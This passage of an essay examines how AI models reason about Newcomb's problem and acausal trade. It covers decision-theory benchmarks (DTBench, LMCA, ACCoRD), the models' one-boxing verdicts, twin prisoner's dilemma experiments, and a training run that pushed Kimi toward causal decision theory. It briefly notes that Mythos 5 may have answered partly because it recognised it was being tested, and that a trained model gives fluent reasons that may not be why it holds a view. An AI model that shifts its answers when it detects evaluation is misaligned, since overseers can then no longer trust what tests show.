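One reply is that hardly anyone has tried yet. If 50 people had spent a fifth of their working time on Newcomb's problem since 1969, they would have put in about 570 years of work. In an example Carlsmith uses, ten copies of one person each think for a thousand years, which makes 10,000 years of work. The newer problems have had much less attention. Some are partly mathematical, and a good enough definition or proof might lead people to agree on those.

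Extra time is less likely to settle the original dispute. Specialists are still split, and the views of philosophers in general hardly changed over a further decade of articles. Idealised people would need to find new arguments or judge the old ones better. They might, but the record so far gives little reason to expect it.

A second reply is that an AI could correct people's plain errors, such as the belief that choosing one box makes the money appear, without trying to remove every difference in outlook. Some larger disagreements may also turn out to be misunderstandings. In the interview *Christiano decision theory excerpt*, Christiano says he thinks everyone is fairly uncertain about causal versus evidential reasoning, but that the dispute about updatelessness is largely about which question decision theory should answer. Philosophers may be asking which act is right, while AI researchers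 are asking what to build. A causalist can believe that two-boxing is right and still advise against building an AI that uses CDT, because building one would have bad consequences.

Christiano suggests that almost everyone would agree to make an AI more updateless if they were specific about the question. This seems right for predictors who will examine the AI after it is built. But a causalist designer is in the same position as the CDT agent at 7 a.m. By the designer's own theory, the best AI would take one box from later predictors and cooperate with later copies, but ignore civilisations that nobody on Earth can affect. An evidentialist designer might want the AI to trade with those civilisations. The two designers could agree about nearly everything they would see the AI do and still disagree about acausal trade. Correcting their errors wouldn't necessarily resolve the disagreement,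 because each could be applying their own theory perfectly.

The procedure also doesn't have to produce a single answer. Under Yudkowsky's original rules, an AI that found too much disagreement would leave the question open or stop. Carlsmith suggests a more tolerant approach, since a person's possible idealised selves could disagree about much and still agree that spending their life eating bricks would be a mistake. Idealised people might likewise agree about every capability question, and about building AIs that cooperate with their own future copies, but still disagree about distant civilisations. An AI could report how the answers varied with the person, the order of the arguments and the method of reflection.

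The designer could then defer on the questions where the answers agreed and leave the rest for later. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) similarly finds that delegating every decision to an AI agent takes extreme trust, but delegating only particular kinds takes much less. But some of the disputed questions may need answers sooner. An AI that meets an agent demanding an immediate commitment has to respond somehow, and if idealised people are divided, its designers will have to choose the default response themselves.

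## How well do AI systems reason about Newcomb-like problems?

Researchers can test AI systems repeatedly, which they can't do with idealised people. The best models now answer nearly all the settled questions about Newcomb-like problems correctly. They are weaker at telling good arguments from bad ones, which is the skill a designer would need on unsettled questions. It is hard to say how they compare with people, because researchers have rarely given people the same tests.

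### Questions with agreed answers

The decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld wrote most of DTBench's 407 capability questions, and his colleague Emery Cooper checked the answers as the second expert. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its AI models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives "what would CDT recommend in this scenario?" as an example of their form. It also includes part of a model's answer about XOR blackmail, a case from the same dataset. The case shows why people with different theories can agree about such questions.

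An agent may be about to suffer a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A perfect predictor knows whether the scandal is coming, and sends the agent a letter asking for $100 million in exactly two situations: there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. The agent knows this rule, and the letter has just arrived.

According to EDT, the agent should pay. If it pays, there must be no scandal, so it loses $100 million in total. If it refuses, there must be a scandal, so it loses $150 million.

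According to CDT, it should refuse. Let q be the probability that the scandal is coming, now that the letter is here. Paying does nothing to prevent the scandal, so in millions of dollars the agent expects to lose 150q + 100 if it pays and 150q if it refuses. Refusing is better by $100 million, whatever q is. (In the earlier case of the researcher with a virus, CDT recommended paying because the payment would stop the attack.)

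FDT also recommends refusing, but it does so by comparing the expected losses of each rule before the letter arrives. Let s be the probability of a scandal, as judged at that time. An agent whose rule is to pay gets the letter whenever there is no scandal, so its expected loss in millions of dollars is 100(1 − s) + 150s. An agent whose rule is to refuse gets the letter only when there is a scandal, so its expected loss is 150s. If s is 1%, the first agent expects to lose $100.5 million and the second $1.5 million.

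Causalists, evidentialists and supporters of FDT can all accept these three results. Even a causalist who thinks paying is absurd would be wrong to say that EDT recommends against it. The three groups can't all agree on whether the agent should pay, so that is an attitude question. The capability question also needs careful wording, because an agent following an updateless version of EDT would choose its policy before the letter arrived and would refuse to pay.

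Epoch AI gives the score for random guessing on DTBench as 40%, which suggests that most questions offer only two or three answers. A guesser would get about 163 of the 407 right. In August 2026, Cooper and colleagues reported that Claude Fable 5 had answered 98% correctly, so it missed about eight. (When Fable 5 refused a question, they used the answer of another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, so a few of the correct answers may not be Fable's own.)

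Some of this success could come from memory. When Mythos 5 considered whether the agent should pay in XOR blackmail, it recognised the case from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper and recalled which answer they defend. But most DTBench questions are original, and Anthropic found that its models did better on the dataset when they could use more computation on each answer. This suggests that they work out at least some of the answers.

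Even a near-perfect score leaves much of what makes acausal questions hard untested. In XOR blackmail, the agent knows that the predictor is perfect and knows the exact conditions under which it sends letters. For a distant civilisation, a judge would first have to estimate Δ, the strength of the link between its choices and ours. Even when the link is stated, models use it differently. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave models a figure for how similar another player was to them. Some models treated the figure as the probability that the other player would choose as they did, while others ignored it.

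Because a benchmark needs agreed answers, it also excludes the questions on which a better judge would be most useful. In the comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a blog post about an earlier Claude model, a member of the DTBench team says that the dataset has very few cases like the smoking lesion, because evidentialists deny that EDT recommends abstaining in realistic versions. The team would like to add more cases that separate EDT from updateless theories. It expects more trouble with cases that separate FDT from updateless EDT, since experts may not agree on where the two differ.

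### Judging other people's arguments

LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) is the larger successor to the rated dataset that includes Aunt Dahlia. It contains 560 texts that defend a position and 1,461 objections to them, on decision theory, other areas of philosophy, AI risk and other subjects. A model rates each objection from 0 to 1 on seven scales, using the same instructions as the human raters.

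The two most important scales are centrality, how much the position depends on the claims the objection attacks, and strength, how far the objection refutes those claims. The instructions illustrate centrality with a position on which X and Y are independent and each 50% likely, and Z is true if either X or Y is, so Z is 75% likely. Without X, the probability of Z falls by one-third, to 50%, so an objection to X has a centrality of about one-third. If the objection only half succeeds, its strength is 0.5, and it refutes about 0.17 of the position (one-third times 0.5).

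The other scales measure how much of the objection is true, how clear it is, how much of it is padding, whether it sticks to a single issue, and how good it is overall. Appeals to authority get no credit for strength. An objection to one-boxing based only on the fact that 73% of specialists take two boxes would score zero on that scale, so a model can't do well on it by deferring to the majority.

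In the 2025 version of the dataset, Cooper and colleagues measured the distance between two sets of ratings by a weighted sum of the differences between them. For an objection that the human rater found reasonably clear, the formula is

loss = 0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (centrality × strength) + 0.1 × clarity + 0.1 × correctness + 0.05 × padding + 0.05 × single issue,

where each term stands for the absolute difference between the two ratings. Zero means complete agreement. One of Claude Opus 4's largest errors concerned the first critic of the Aunt Dahlia argument, who objected that a premise about Dahlia's beliefs already contains an "ought". The model saw that the premise only describes a belief, but decided that it "smuggles in normative content" anyway. It gave the objection 0.9 for strength, 1 for correctness and 0.9 overall, where Emery Cooper had given it zero for all three. They agreed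 on everything else, so the loss was 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.73. Another human rater, Linh Chi Nguyen, came within 0.045 of Cooper on the same objection.

This mistake would be serious in a judge of acausal questions, because arguments about Newcomb's problem often depend on distinctions like the one between a claim and a report that somebody believes it. Asking models to reason at length before answering didn't reliably help in 2025. Claude Opus 4.1 did slightly better and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly worse, and the differences were generally small enough to be due to chance. The team's best guess was that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, and that the training doesn't carry over to philosophy.

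According to Epoch AI, a model's LMCA score on the public leaderboard is now the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. A model that is consistently 0.1 harsher than the experts is not penalised, which is sensible if you mainly want to know whether it can tell better arguments from worse ones.

The expert ratings come from very few people. Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 objections, and Oesterheld rated those 16. With 2,140 ratings in total, at least 782 objections, more than half, were rated by only one person. Other researchers have adopted this standard. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) scores its models on 747 of the objections by how closely they match a single reference rater.

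Some evidence suggests that the ratings measure more than one person's opinions. In a trial with several raters, Cooper and colleagues found that people closely agreed about the strength of one objection even when they disagreed about whether its conclusion was true. This fits the idea that skill at judging arguments is separate from the verdicts a person favours. After discussion, nearly all the raters' large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less.

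One remaining disagreement was about a thought experiment. A text argued that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only active interference can do that. The objection was that if one person is born without legs and another has their legs removed by the government at birth, it is odd to call only the second person unfree to walk. Cooper rated this objection 0.35 overall, and three colleagues rated it 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. They differed on how compelling they found the example. Much of the argument over Newcomb's problem relies on examples like this, such as Elga's electrical outlets, so I expect the ratings to be least objective there.

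Raters also face a problem when a text rests on a disputed conclusion, such as the claim that one ought to one-box, and the objection simply denies it. To rate the objection, they effectively have to decide who is right, and a model whose decision theory differs from the rater's may lose marks for that reason alone. Cooper and colleagues say this caused much less disagreement than differences over what a text meant, but allow that other raters might have had a different experience.

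A model might also do well for reasons unrelated to philosophy. In the 2025 version, long objections written by the researchers were almost always strong, while those written by AI were disproportionately weak, so a model that recognised the researchers' prose style could get many ratings roughly right without following the arguments. LMCA's contribution to the leaderboard also measures only how well models judge arguments supplied by others. The team has a way to test whether models can produce good objections of their own, but doesn't yet count the results. This omission is important if the dispute over Newcomb's problem needs new arguments.

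### Checking for contradictions

ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains) tests for conflicts between separate instances of a model, such as when one instance gives A a lower probability than another gives A and B together. The test doesn't depend on anyone's view of which arguments are good.

AI models wrote almost 14,000 constraints of 18 types for the dataset, and an automated process filtered them. All of them concern numerical probabilities or preference rankings. The team checked and approved 567 by hand and uses only those for the published index.

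A designer learns more from a bad result on a consistency test than from a good one. If two instances of the same model give conflicting answers about acausal trade, the advice a designer gets depends partly on which instance replied. A dogmatic model could also get a good result, and consistency on 567 constraints about many subjects doesn't guarantee consistency about acausal trade.

### The combined score

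Cooper and colleagues combine the three tests into the Conceptual Reasoning Index (CRI):

CRI = 0.6 × LMCA + 0.2 × ACCoRD + 0.2 × DTBench.

The team scales scores so that random guessing, which gets 40% on DTBench, earns 0. A DTBench result of 98% therefore becomes (98 − 40)/(100 − 40), or about 97 out of 100. Noise limits even an ideal judge to about 85 on LMCA, while perfect consistency and perfect DTBench answers would each earn 100. The team therefore puts the highest realistic score at about 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100, or 91.

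On August 10, 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6 (95% confidence interval ±2.1). If it did about as well on DTBench as Fable 5, it got about 19 points from that test and 54 of a possible 71 from the other two. In that case, it lost nearly all of its missing points on judging arguments and staying consistent. Fable 5 beats Opus 5 on many other benchmarks but scored lower on this one, so the best general-purpose model isn't necessarily the best judge of arguments.

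| Test | Share of the index | Highest realistic score | State of the best models, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTBench | 20% | about 100 | 98% of answers correct |
| ACCoRD | 20% | 100 | well below the ceiling |
| LMCA | 60% | about 85 | well below the ceiling |

Scores for the leading companies' best models have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, with no sign of levelling off. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that models will start to approach the LMCA ceiling around August 2027, but are very unsure about ACCoRD. DTBench can add almost nothing more to the total, so nearly all further gains have to come from the two harder tests.

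The August figures probably understate what models can do now, because Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.1. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on its system card, calls it the most capable public model of its time "by a healthy margin". Any newer score would still depend largely on the same two people, because tests that rely heavily on Cooper and Oesterheld's judgment make up 80% of the index. They rated the LMCA arguments and also wrote or checked the DTBench answers. The team built the index in collaboration with Anthropic, whose model scored highest, though that doesn't imply that the scoring favours Anthropic.

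### What a checkable answer would add

AI systems have progressed from answering exam questions in mathematics to helping solve open problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announces a model that scores 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult problems, and has helped solve long-standing open problems.

Fable 5 has the same percentage on DTBench, but a designer can't draw the same conclusion from it. When a model proves an unsolved conjecture, mathematicians who doubted its ability or expected the opposite result can check the proof line by line instead of trusting the model. A one-boxer can check the arithmetic and logic in a model's argument for two-boxing, but will probably reject one of the premises, as one-boxers did when a philosopher offered the same argument. Good marks on capability questions make it less likely that the model made a mistake in reasoning from its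 premises to its conclusion, but they are no reason to prefer its premises to anyone else's.

This difference also affects how models improve. Cooper and colleagues explain that current training depends on plenty of data and reliable feedback, so models tend to be worse where nobody can verify the answer by experiment or proof. A developer can reward a model for correct proofs without knowing what they will look like. To train a model on philosophical arguments, the developer needs somebody to rate them, and the model learns to agree with that person. If the person judges arguments well, the training may be very useful, but it could also pass on their blind spots, which their own ratings wouldn't reveal.

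Some acausal questions have a mathematical part. A model could prove what a precisely defined theory recommends in a new case, or that two theories always agree under certain conditions, and people on both sides of a dispute could check the proof. This could help with several of the problems on Wei Dai's list, though people would still have to agree that the definitions captured what they meant.

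### Are the models better than people?

The DTBench and ACCoRD results from Epoch AI and from Cooper and colleagues cover only models. No one seems to have directly compared people and models on either test. Oesterheld and Cooper would presumably get nearly everything right on DTBench, but they supplied the answer key, so their scores would be weak evidence of how well decision theorists in general would do.

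ACCoRD would be hard to give to people, because someone who has just given one probability can make their next answer consistent with it. Separate instances of a model can't do this because they have no access to one another's answers. With human participants, an experimenter would have to leave weeks between related questions, and people might reasonably change their minds in that time.

The nearest thing to a human baseline comes from the 2025 version of the argument dataset. Cooper and colleagues measured how far three other researchers were from Emery Cooper's first ratings, and compared them with GPT-5, the best model they tested:

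| Researcher | Objections rated | Researcher's average loss | GPT-5's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Linh Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |

GPT-5's loss was between 28% and 50% larger than the researchers'. The researchers had an advantage because they worked together on the dataset and discussed their disagreements, which would tend to make their standards more alike. Scores have also risen steadily since GPT-5, so the gap must be smaller today, though the best models in August 2026 were still well short of the agreement that the team expects from an ideal judge.

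The trial with several raters, which used 52 objections, also provides rare evidence of how extra reflection affects people's judgements. The raters discussed their ratings in meetings for seven or eight hours, and also in writing. They were told to change a rating only because of an argument, not because others disagreed. Before the discussion, each rater's average distance from the group's final average was between 0.081 and 0.127, and afterwards it was between 0.058 and 0.069. GPT-5, which took no part in the discussion, had an average distance of 0.169.

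Some of that convergence is automatic, because each person's final ratings helped to determine the average. But Cooper had rechecked most of her ratings before she saw anyone else's, and this alone brought her from 0.123 to 0.077. She could consult the best AI judges' ratings while rechecking, but thought they helped much less than looking again. This modestly supports the idea that people judge arguments better with more time. The same may be true of AI systems, and a fairer contest would have let several instances of GPT-5 argue with one another before giving their final ratings.

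None of the raters was a member of the general public, so we don't know whether Opus 5 judges arguments better than most people do. We would be surprised if the average person could match Fable 5 on DTBench, because many participants in experiments on Newcomb's problem failed simple comprehension checks. But those participants answered quickly and were paid about a dollar, while the models ran at their highest effort settings.

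## What do AI systems conclude, and where do their verdicts come from?

The models that answer capability questions almost perfectly also nearly always take one box on attitude questions. When researchers asked two of the strongest models which theory is correct, both named FDT. Most decision theorists take both boxes, so a designer would get a different answer by deferring to today's AI systems than by deferring to specialists. How much the models' agreement should count depends on how they came to agree.

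### Near-unanimous verdicts

In June 2025, a blogger turned off web search and asked nine models from seven companies, "Would you one-box or two-box in Newcomb's problem?" According to *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* (2025), all nine chose one box, though Mistral's model first replied that it had no preferences and chose only when pressed. The blogger had expected a majority and was surprised to find no exceptions. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, describes the same result with seven newer models. (A "thirder" is someone who gives a particular answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle in anthropic reasoning.)

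Both posts rely on a handful of chat replies from each model. A University of Latvia thesis, *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās* ("The decision-theoretic behaviour of large language models in Newcomb-type problems"), is more systematic. It tested 15 leading models on 64 problems that varied in the type of case, the story and the payoffs. This produced 5,760 answers, an average of six per model for each problem. On average, the models supported EDT's recommendation over CDT's 84% of the time.

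Some of that 84% may reflect confusion. The models got 93.8% of the thesis's questions about EDT right, but only 48.7% of those about CDT. A model that tended to give EDT's answer whichever theory the question named would produce this pattern, and it would also appear to favour EDT when asked for its own view. The newest models rarely make such mistakes, so confusion is less likely to explain their answers.

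*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT all 100 times they were asked for their favourite decision theory in August 2026. But Fable often added that it preferred LessWrong-style theories in general, a group that also includes UDT.

One model's 100 replies for FDT show that its answer is stable, because such a run would be unlikely if the model produced a different answer more than about 3% of the time. The replies don't count as 100 independent judgements, because they all come from the same weights.

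### Evidential or functional?

DTBench's attitude questions cover many more cases, but the scoring leaves out FDT. When Anthropic gave these questions to its recent models, the models with higher capability scores agreed with EDT more often, as researchers had found with earlier models. A model also tended to agree with EDT more often when it could use more computation on each answer.

EDT and FDT recommend the same thing on most of these questions, so the score can't show which of them a model prefers. Anthropic therefore looked at 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 had explicitly worked out what FDT or a close relative would recommend. In 90 of them, the model concluded that FDT agreed with EDT, and it always gave their shared answer. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT instead, and it followed FDT in 10. One of those 10 was XOR blackmail, where it refused to pay.

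The 12 disagreements are more informative than the 90 agreements, because a committed evidentialist would have chosen differently in them. Anthropic had no expert answers for what FDT recommends on these questions, so the count depends on the model having applied the theory correctly. Anthropic also acknowledges that Mythos 5 may have answered as it did partly because it recognised that it was being tested.

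The smoking lesion gives similar but weaker evidence. In the early 2026 conversations, every model that answered would smoke, though Kimi had little confidence and Alibaba's Qwen declined to give a personal answer. This counts only against the simple version of EDT, since causalists would smoke too, as would evidentialists who accept the tickle defence.

After excluding some badly suited questions, Emery Cooper examined 17 on which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, didn't fully agree with EDT. She thought EDT and FDT gave the same answer on 13 of them, so the model had departed from both. Ordinary EDT differed from FDT and updateless EDT on only two. FDT therefore doesn't explain most of this model's departures from EDT, and some of them may be mistakes.

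Another 16 of the model's partly non-EDT responses came from the questions she left aside. She calls these "confounded" because the answer depends on more than one's decision theory. In one, an AI assistant notices that Alice's program will produce an agent that behaves more in line with CDT than with EDT, and the model must say whether the assistant has to warn Alice. Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times. That counts as the CDT answer, but an evidentialist might also think that Alice doesn't need a warning.

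It may not matter much whether we call the models' view FDT or updateless EDT. A commenter on *Opus 4.7 Part 1* doesn't know of any case where the two very clearly lead to different choices. The models' preference for this group of theories over CDT is much better established than their preference for any one theory in the group.

### Smaller prizes

The early 2026 post also tested whether the models would change their answer if the opaque box could hold only $1,001 instead of $1 million. Brian Tomasik had suggested this variant because it reverses the argument from hedging. Even with a perfect predictor, one-boxing is now only $1 better than two-boxing under EDT, but still $1,000 worse under CDT. Someone hedging between the theories would have to be more than 99.9% sure of EDT to take one box, compared with about 0.1% for the original prize.

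If the predictor can err, even EDT may recommend taking both boxes. It favours one box only when the predictor's accuracy exceeds the general threshold (L + S)/(2L), which here is 2,001/2,002, or about 99.95%. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the expected value of taking one box is about $991, and that of taking both is about $1,010.

DeepSeek's model and Kimi switched to two boxes, and Google's Gemini lost much of its confidence. DeepSeek's model and xAI's Grok both calculated the expected winnings at 99% accuracy and got similar figures, but Grok still took one box. The post calls Grok's answer more principled, though the principle is unclear, since EDT and FDT would both take both boxes for the extra $19 in expected winnings.

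Claude also stuck with one box, arguing that it would get $1,001 instead of $1,000, which is right if the predictor never errs. It added that the size of the original prize had been part of one-boxing's appeal, and that two-boxing now felt more tempting. So at least some of the agreement on the standard problem comes from its lopsided payoffs, which favour one-boxing even for someone who thinks CDT is probably correct.

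### Playing against a similar model

In pilot tests, the 2025 blogger found that models cooperated in the twin prisoner's dilemma less readily than they took one box in Newcomb's problem, although the two problems have the same structure. Kundu and colleagues studied this kind of cooperation more thoroughly. They gave nine models a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar the other player was to them, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. They sampled each decision ten times, and also ran the game without mentioning similarity.

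| Model | Similarity not mentioned | Similarity of 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | defects | cooperates |
| GPT 5.4 mini | defects | defects |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | defects | defects |
| GPT-4o | mixes the two | mixes the two |

The six models in the first row defected when the stated similarity was 0% and reached full cooperation between 60% and 80% similarity. Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but its cooperation fell to zero as similarity rose further.

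An evidentialist might switch in much the same range, depending on what the figure means. Take the payoffs in Soares and Fallenstein's dilemma: 2 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, or 3 for a lone defector and 0 for the other player. Suppose that s is the probability that the other player makes the same choice as you. Cooperating is worth 2s and defecting is worth s + 3(1 − s), so cooperating is better when

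2s > 3 − 2s,

or s > 75%. Models that read the figure as a probability usually made a different assumption, that a player who didn't match them would defect. Cooperating is then still worth 2s, but defecting is always worth 1, and the threshold falls to 50%.

The models' written reasoning suggests that they weren't simply being kind. Kundu and colleagues had another model classify the reasons given, and it found self-interest in every setting but seldom concern for the players' total payoff. The share of replies arguing that similar players will reach the same conclusion rose with the stated similarity, reaching as much as 96%.

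GPT 5.4 mini, by contrast, tended to treat the other player's choice as outside its control, and defected even at 100%. CDT also recommends defecting, yet every OpenAI model in the two informal surveys took one box. The surveys used different and mostly larger models, so this doesn't prove that any one model acts against its stated view. A researcher would need to give the same model both problems to show that.

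The models did less well at judging when a similarity score was informative. Kundu and colleagues told five of them that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which provide no evidence about how anyone will play. Gemini and Claude responded to it anyway. DeepSeek and Gemma generally recognised it as noise, but when the score reached 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. People make similar mistakes, as Naito and Shirado's random-wheel group showed.

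Wording also affected how often models cooperated. Some cooperated much less when the score measured differences instead of similarities. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but wasn't available.

The researchers also measured the models' actual similarity by comparing their answers on existing tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the answers differed so much that the models almost always defected when given the similarity score. Their average payoff was 1.02, where universal defection would give 1 and universal cooperation 2. When each model instead assessed the similarity itself by reading the other's answers and reasoning, the models judged themselves much more alike, and the average payoff rose to 1.62.

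The models earned more only because both sides were generous in judging how similar they were to each other. Against a player who judged this more accurately, the generous model would cooperate and the other player would defect. An AI considering acausal trade would also have to judge similarity itself, and it couldn't check the result. A model can accept EDT or FDT and still make bad trades because it overestimates how similar other agents are to it.

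### How training can teach a model to defect

The Kimi experiment shows how a model's decision theory can change without anyone giving it an argument. The researchers wrote 32 prompts, each describing a game between Kimi K2.6 and another instance of the same model reading the same prompt. In one, two stallholders at a fair must each decide whether to hold their price or slash it. If both hold, each gets 1 point, and if both slash, each gets 0. If only one slashes, that stallholder gets 2 and the other gets −1. The prompts avoided words such as "prisoner" and "cooperate", but Kimi reliably recognised the prisoner's dilemma.

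At each training step, Kimi answered each prompt 16 times. The researchers scored every answer by how it would do, on average, against the other 15. If a share c of those 15 cooperate, a cooperating answer scores

c × 1 + (1 − c) × (−1) = 2c − 1,

while a defecting answer scores

c × 2 + (1 − c) × 0 = 2c.

Defecting is therefore worth one more point, whatever c is. The training algorithm compares each answer's score with the average for its group of 16. It then makes the reasoning behind above-average answers more likely and the reasoning behind below-average answers less likely.

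| Cooperators in the group of 16 | Cooperator's score | Defector's score | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
| 12 | 0.47 | 1.60 | 0.75 |
| 8 | −0.07 | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| 4 | −0.60 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| 0 | – | 0.00 | 0.00 |

(The gap in the table is slightly more than one point because a cooperator has one fewer cooperator among its opponents than a defector does.)

The group average equals the share of answers that cooperate, so Kimi would do best by cooperating every time. But the algorithm compares answers only within a group, where those that defect always score higher. It therefore rewards defection at every stage, and the average falls from 1 towards 0 as Kimi learns.

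If all 16 answers cooperate, their scores are equal and the algorithm changes nothing. But this doesn't keep a model cooperative for long. If Kimi defected only 1% of the time, about 15% of its groups of 16 would include at least one defection, and the algorithm would reinforce the defection.

The scoring rule works like the dominance argument, since it treats the other 15 choices as fixed and compares how well each act does against them. An evidentialist would object that Kimi's choice is evidence about what the other instances do. A developer could make training favour cooperation instead by rewarding every answer in a group according to how the group's average compares with those of other groups.

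But EDT doesn't always recommend cooperating in this game. Kimi's answers are partly random, so another instance can choose differently. If Kimi knew that it cooperated exactly 60% of the time, it would learn nothing new about the other instance from its present choice. Δ would be zero, and EDT would recommend defecting. If Kimi knew that it always made the same choice, but not which one, Δ would be 1, and EDT would recommend cooperating.

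Suppose Kimi assigned equal probability to every rate of cooperation from 0% to 100%. After cooperating, it should expect the other instance to cooperate with a probability of two-thirds, and after defecting, one-third, so Δ is 1/3. A player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2, so EDT recommends cooperating only if Δ is above 1/2, and Kimi should defect. A model could learn to defect in these games without giving up EDT, if it also learned how often it cooperates.

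The researchers had theoretical reasons to expect training to favour CDT. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied simpler learners that estimate how much reward each act brings. They proved that when rewards depend on the learner's general habits as well as its acts, a learner that explores enough can settle only on behaviour characteristic of CDT.

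Newcomb's problem illustrates why. Suppose a predictor knows that a learner takes one box 90% of the time but can't foresee any particular choice, so it fills the opaque box 90% of the time. The learner averages $900,000 when it takes one box and $901,000 when it takes both. It therefore takes both more often, the predictor fills the box less often, and the learner earns less even though it always favours the act that has paid slightly more.

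### What changed in Kimi

Training converged after 70 steps. The researchers then asked Kimi for its favourite decision theory 1,000 times, and it named CDT 3.4 times as often as before training. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way, a net change of about 32% of the answers that had originally agreed only with EDT. Chance would very rarely produce such an uneven split. Kimi could still work out what the theories recommend, answering just under 90% of the capability questions correctly.

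Only 3 of the 24 answers concerned a prisoner's dilemma against a copy. Another 7 involved a predictor and 8 involved several parties, so the effect clearly spread beyond the kind of game used in training. It is less clear that the effect spread to abstract questions on DTBench, because three abstract answers moved towards CDT but the only two answers that moved towards EDT were also abstract. Kimi's replies about which decision theory is correct are better evidence that its general views changed.

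Those views still depended on the wording of the question. Before training, Kimi never agreed that cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational, and afterwards it agreed 18 times out of 20. But when the researchers asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, it answered no all 20 times, both before and after training. Most people on LessWrong recommend cooperating, so the trained model contradicted itself. In its written reasoning, it seems to have returned to the view that cooperation is rational.

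The researchers trained one model in a very simple setting, designed to make the effect as easy as possible to observe. They think it very unlikely that companies will train commercial models on games this close to the twin prisoner's dilemma. In more realistic games with several agents, the pressure towards CDT may be much weaker and noisier, although there may also be much more training overall. A company might easily reverse the effect with further training. Nobody has a good estimate of how large the effect would be in practice, and so far stronger models' answers have favoured CDT less.

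### Better arguments or a common source?

The two main explanations for why AI systems agree so much are that they found the better arguments and that they absorbed a view common in their training text. Their agreement would be a reason to favour one-boxing if the first is right, but under the second it would only reflect the opinions of the people who wrote the text.

Agreement among the models, like agreement among the specialists, is much weaker evidence if their verdicts aren't independent. They probably aren't, because companies train the models on much of the same text and, as the 2025 blogger suggests, may copy one another's methods.

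That text contains plenty of support for both sides. The models' verdicts are much closer to those of LessWrong's readers than to those of decision theorists. In a 2013 survey, the readers favoured one box by 63% to 7%. The forum's writers also developed and promoted FDT and UDT. None of the models in the 2025 survey mentioned FDT, but the blogger had asked only which boxes they would take.

The resemblance extends beyond decision theory. Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* describes how the philosopher David Freeborn gave the 2020 PhilPapers survey to a variety of models. They often agreed with one another where philosophers disagree, and their answers tended to match the views of "Bayesian rationalists" and effective altruists, for example in favouring vegetarian or vegan diets. A new insight into Newcomb's problem wouldn't explain why a model shares that community's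 views on food. But the community may reason well about many subjects, and the models may agree with it for good reasons.

Freeborn also warns against assuming that these answers are beliefs, because models often play a role and may change their answers under pressure. Another source of agreement could be the people who rate models' replies during training. The early 2026 post suggests that these raters may reward one-boxing because it sounds thoughtful and cooperative.

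The best evidence for the first explanation is that more capable models favour EDT and FDT more strongly. But newer models are usually more capable and also have different training text, so we can't tell which difference matters. Anthropic's tests with extra computation avoid this problem because they compare each model with itself. If a model agrees with EDT more after thinking for longer, its training text can't be the whole explanation. But longer thinking also gives it more chances to recall FDT, which Mythos 5 mentioned in most of its transcripts at the highest setting.

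The models probably got their preference for these theories from their training text. They seem to have real skill in applying the theories to cases that the text doesn't cover, and extra computation would help them do this.

The Kimi experiment shows that a model can come to favour a theory, and defend it fluently, after training that contained no argument for it. In one published transcript where Kimi sides with CDT, it recalls the 2009 PhilPapers figures with the two sides swapped, notices that they contradict its memory of a two-boxing majority, and then decides that it doesn't need the true figures. So when a model gives good reasons for FDT, we can't assume that those reasons are why it favours the theory. But the experiment doesn't establish that models favour FDT only out of habit. A developer could probably train a model to deny Pythagoras's theorem too, and that wouldn't mean the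 model had accepted the theorem only out of habit.

Researchers could test the two explanations by removing all discussion of Newcomb's problem from a model's training text, then teaching it each theory and showing it equally good statements of the arguments on each side. If several models trained this way favoured one-boxing, and those better at judging other arguments favoured it more, it would be hard to maintain that they had just absorbed the view. If they divided as people do, or if a second version of the experiment gave one side more text and they favoured whichever side that was, absorption would be the better explanation.

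An easier test would start with copies of one model, each trained to favour CDT, EDT or FDT. The researchers would give all the copies the same arguments and plenty of time to consider them. If the copies ended up with the same theory, that would suggest that the arguments had some influence of their own. The researchers would need to make the training towards each theory strong enough, since otherwise the copies might just return to the view they had absorbed before it.

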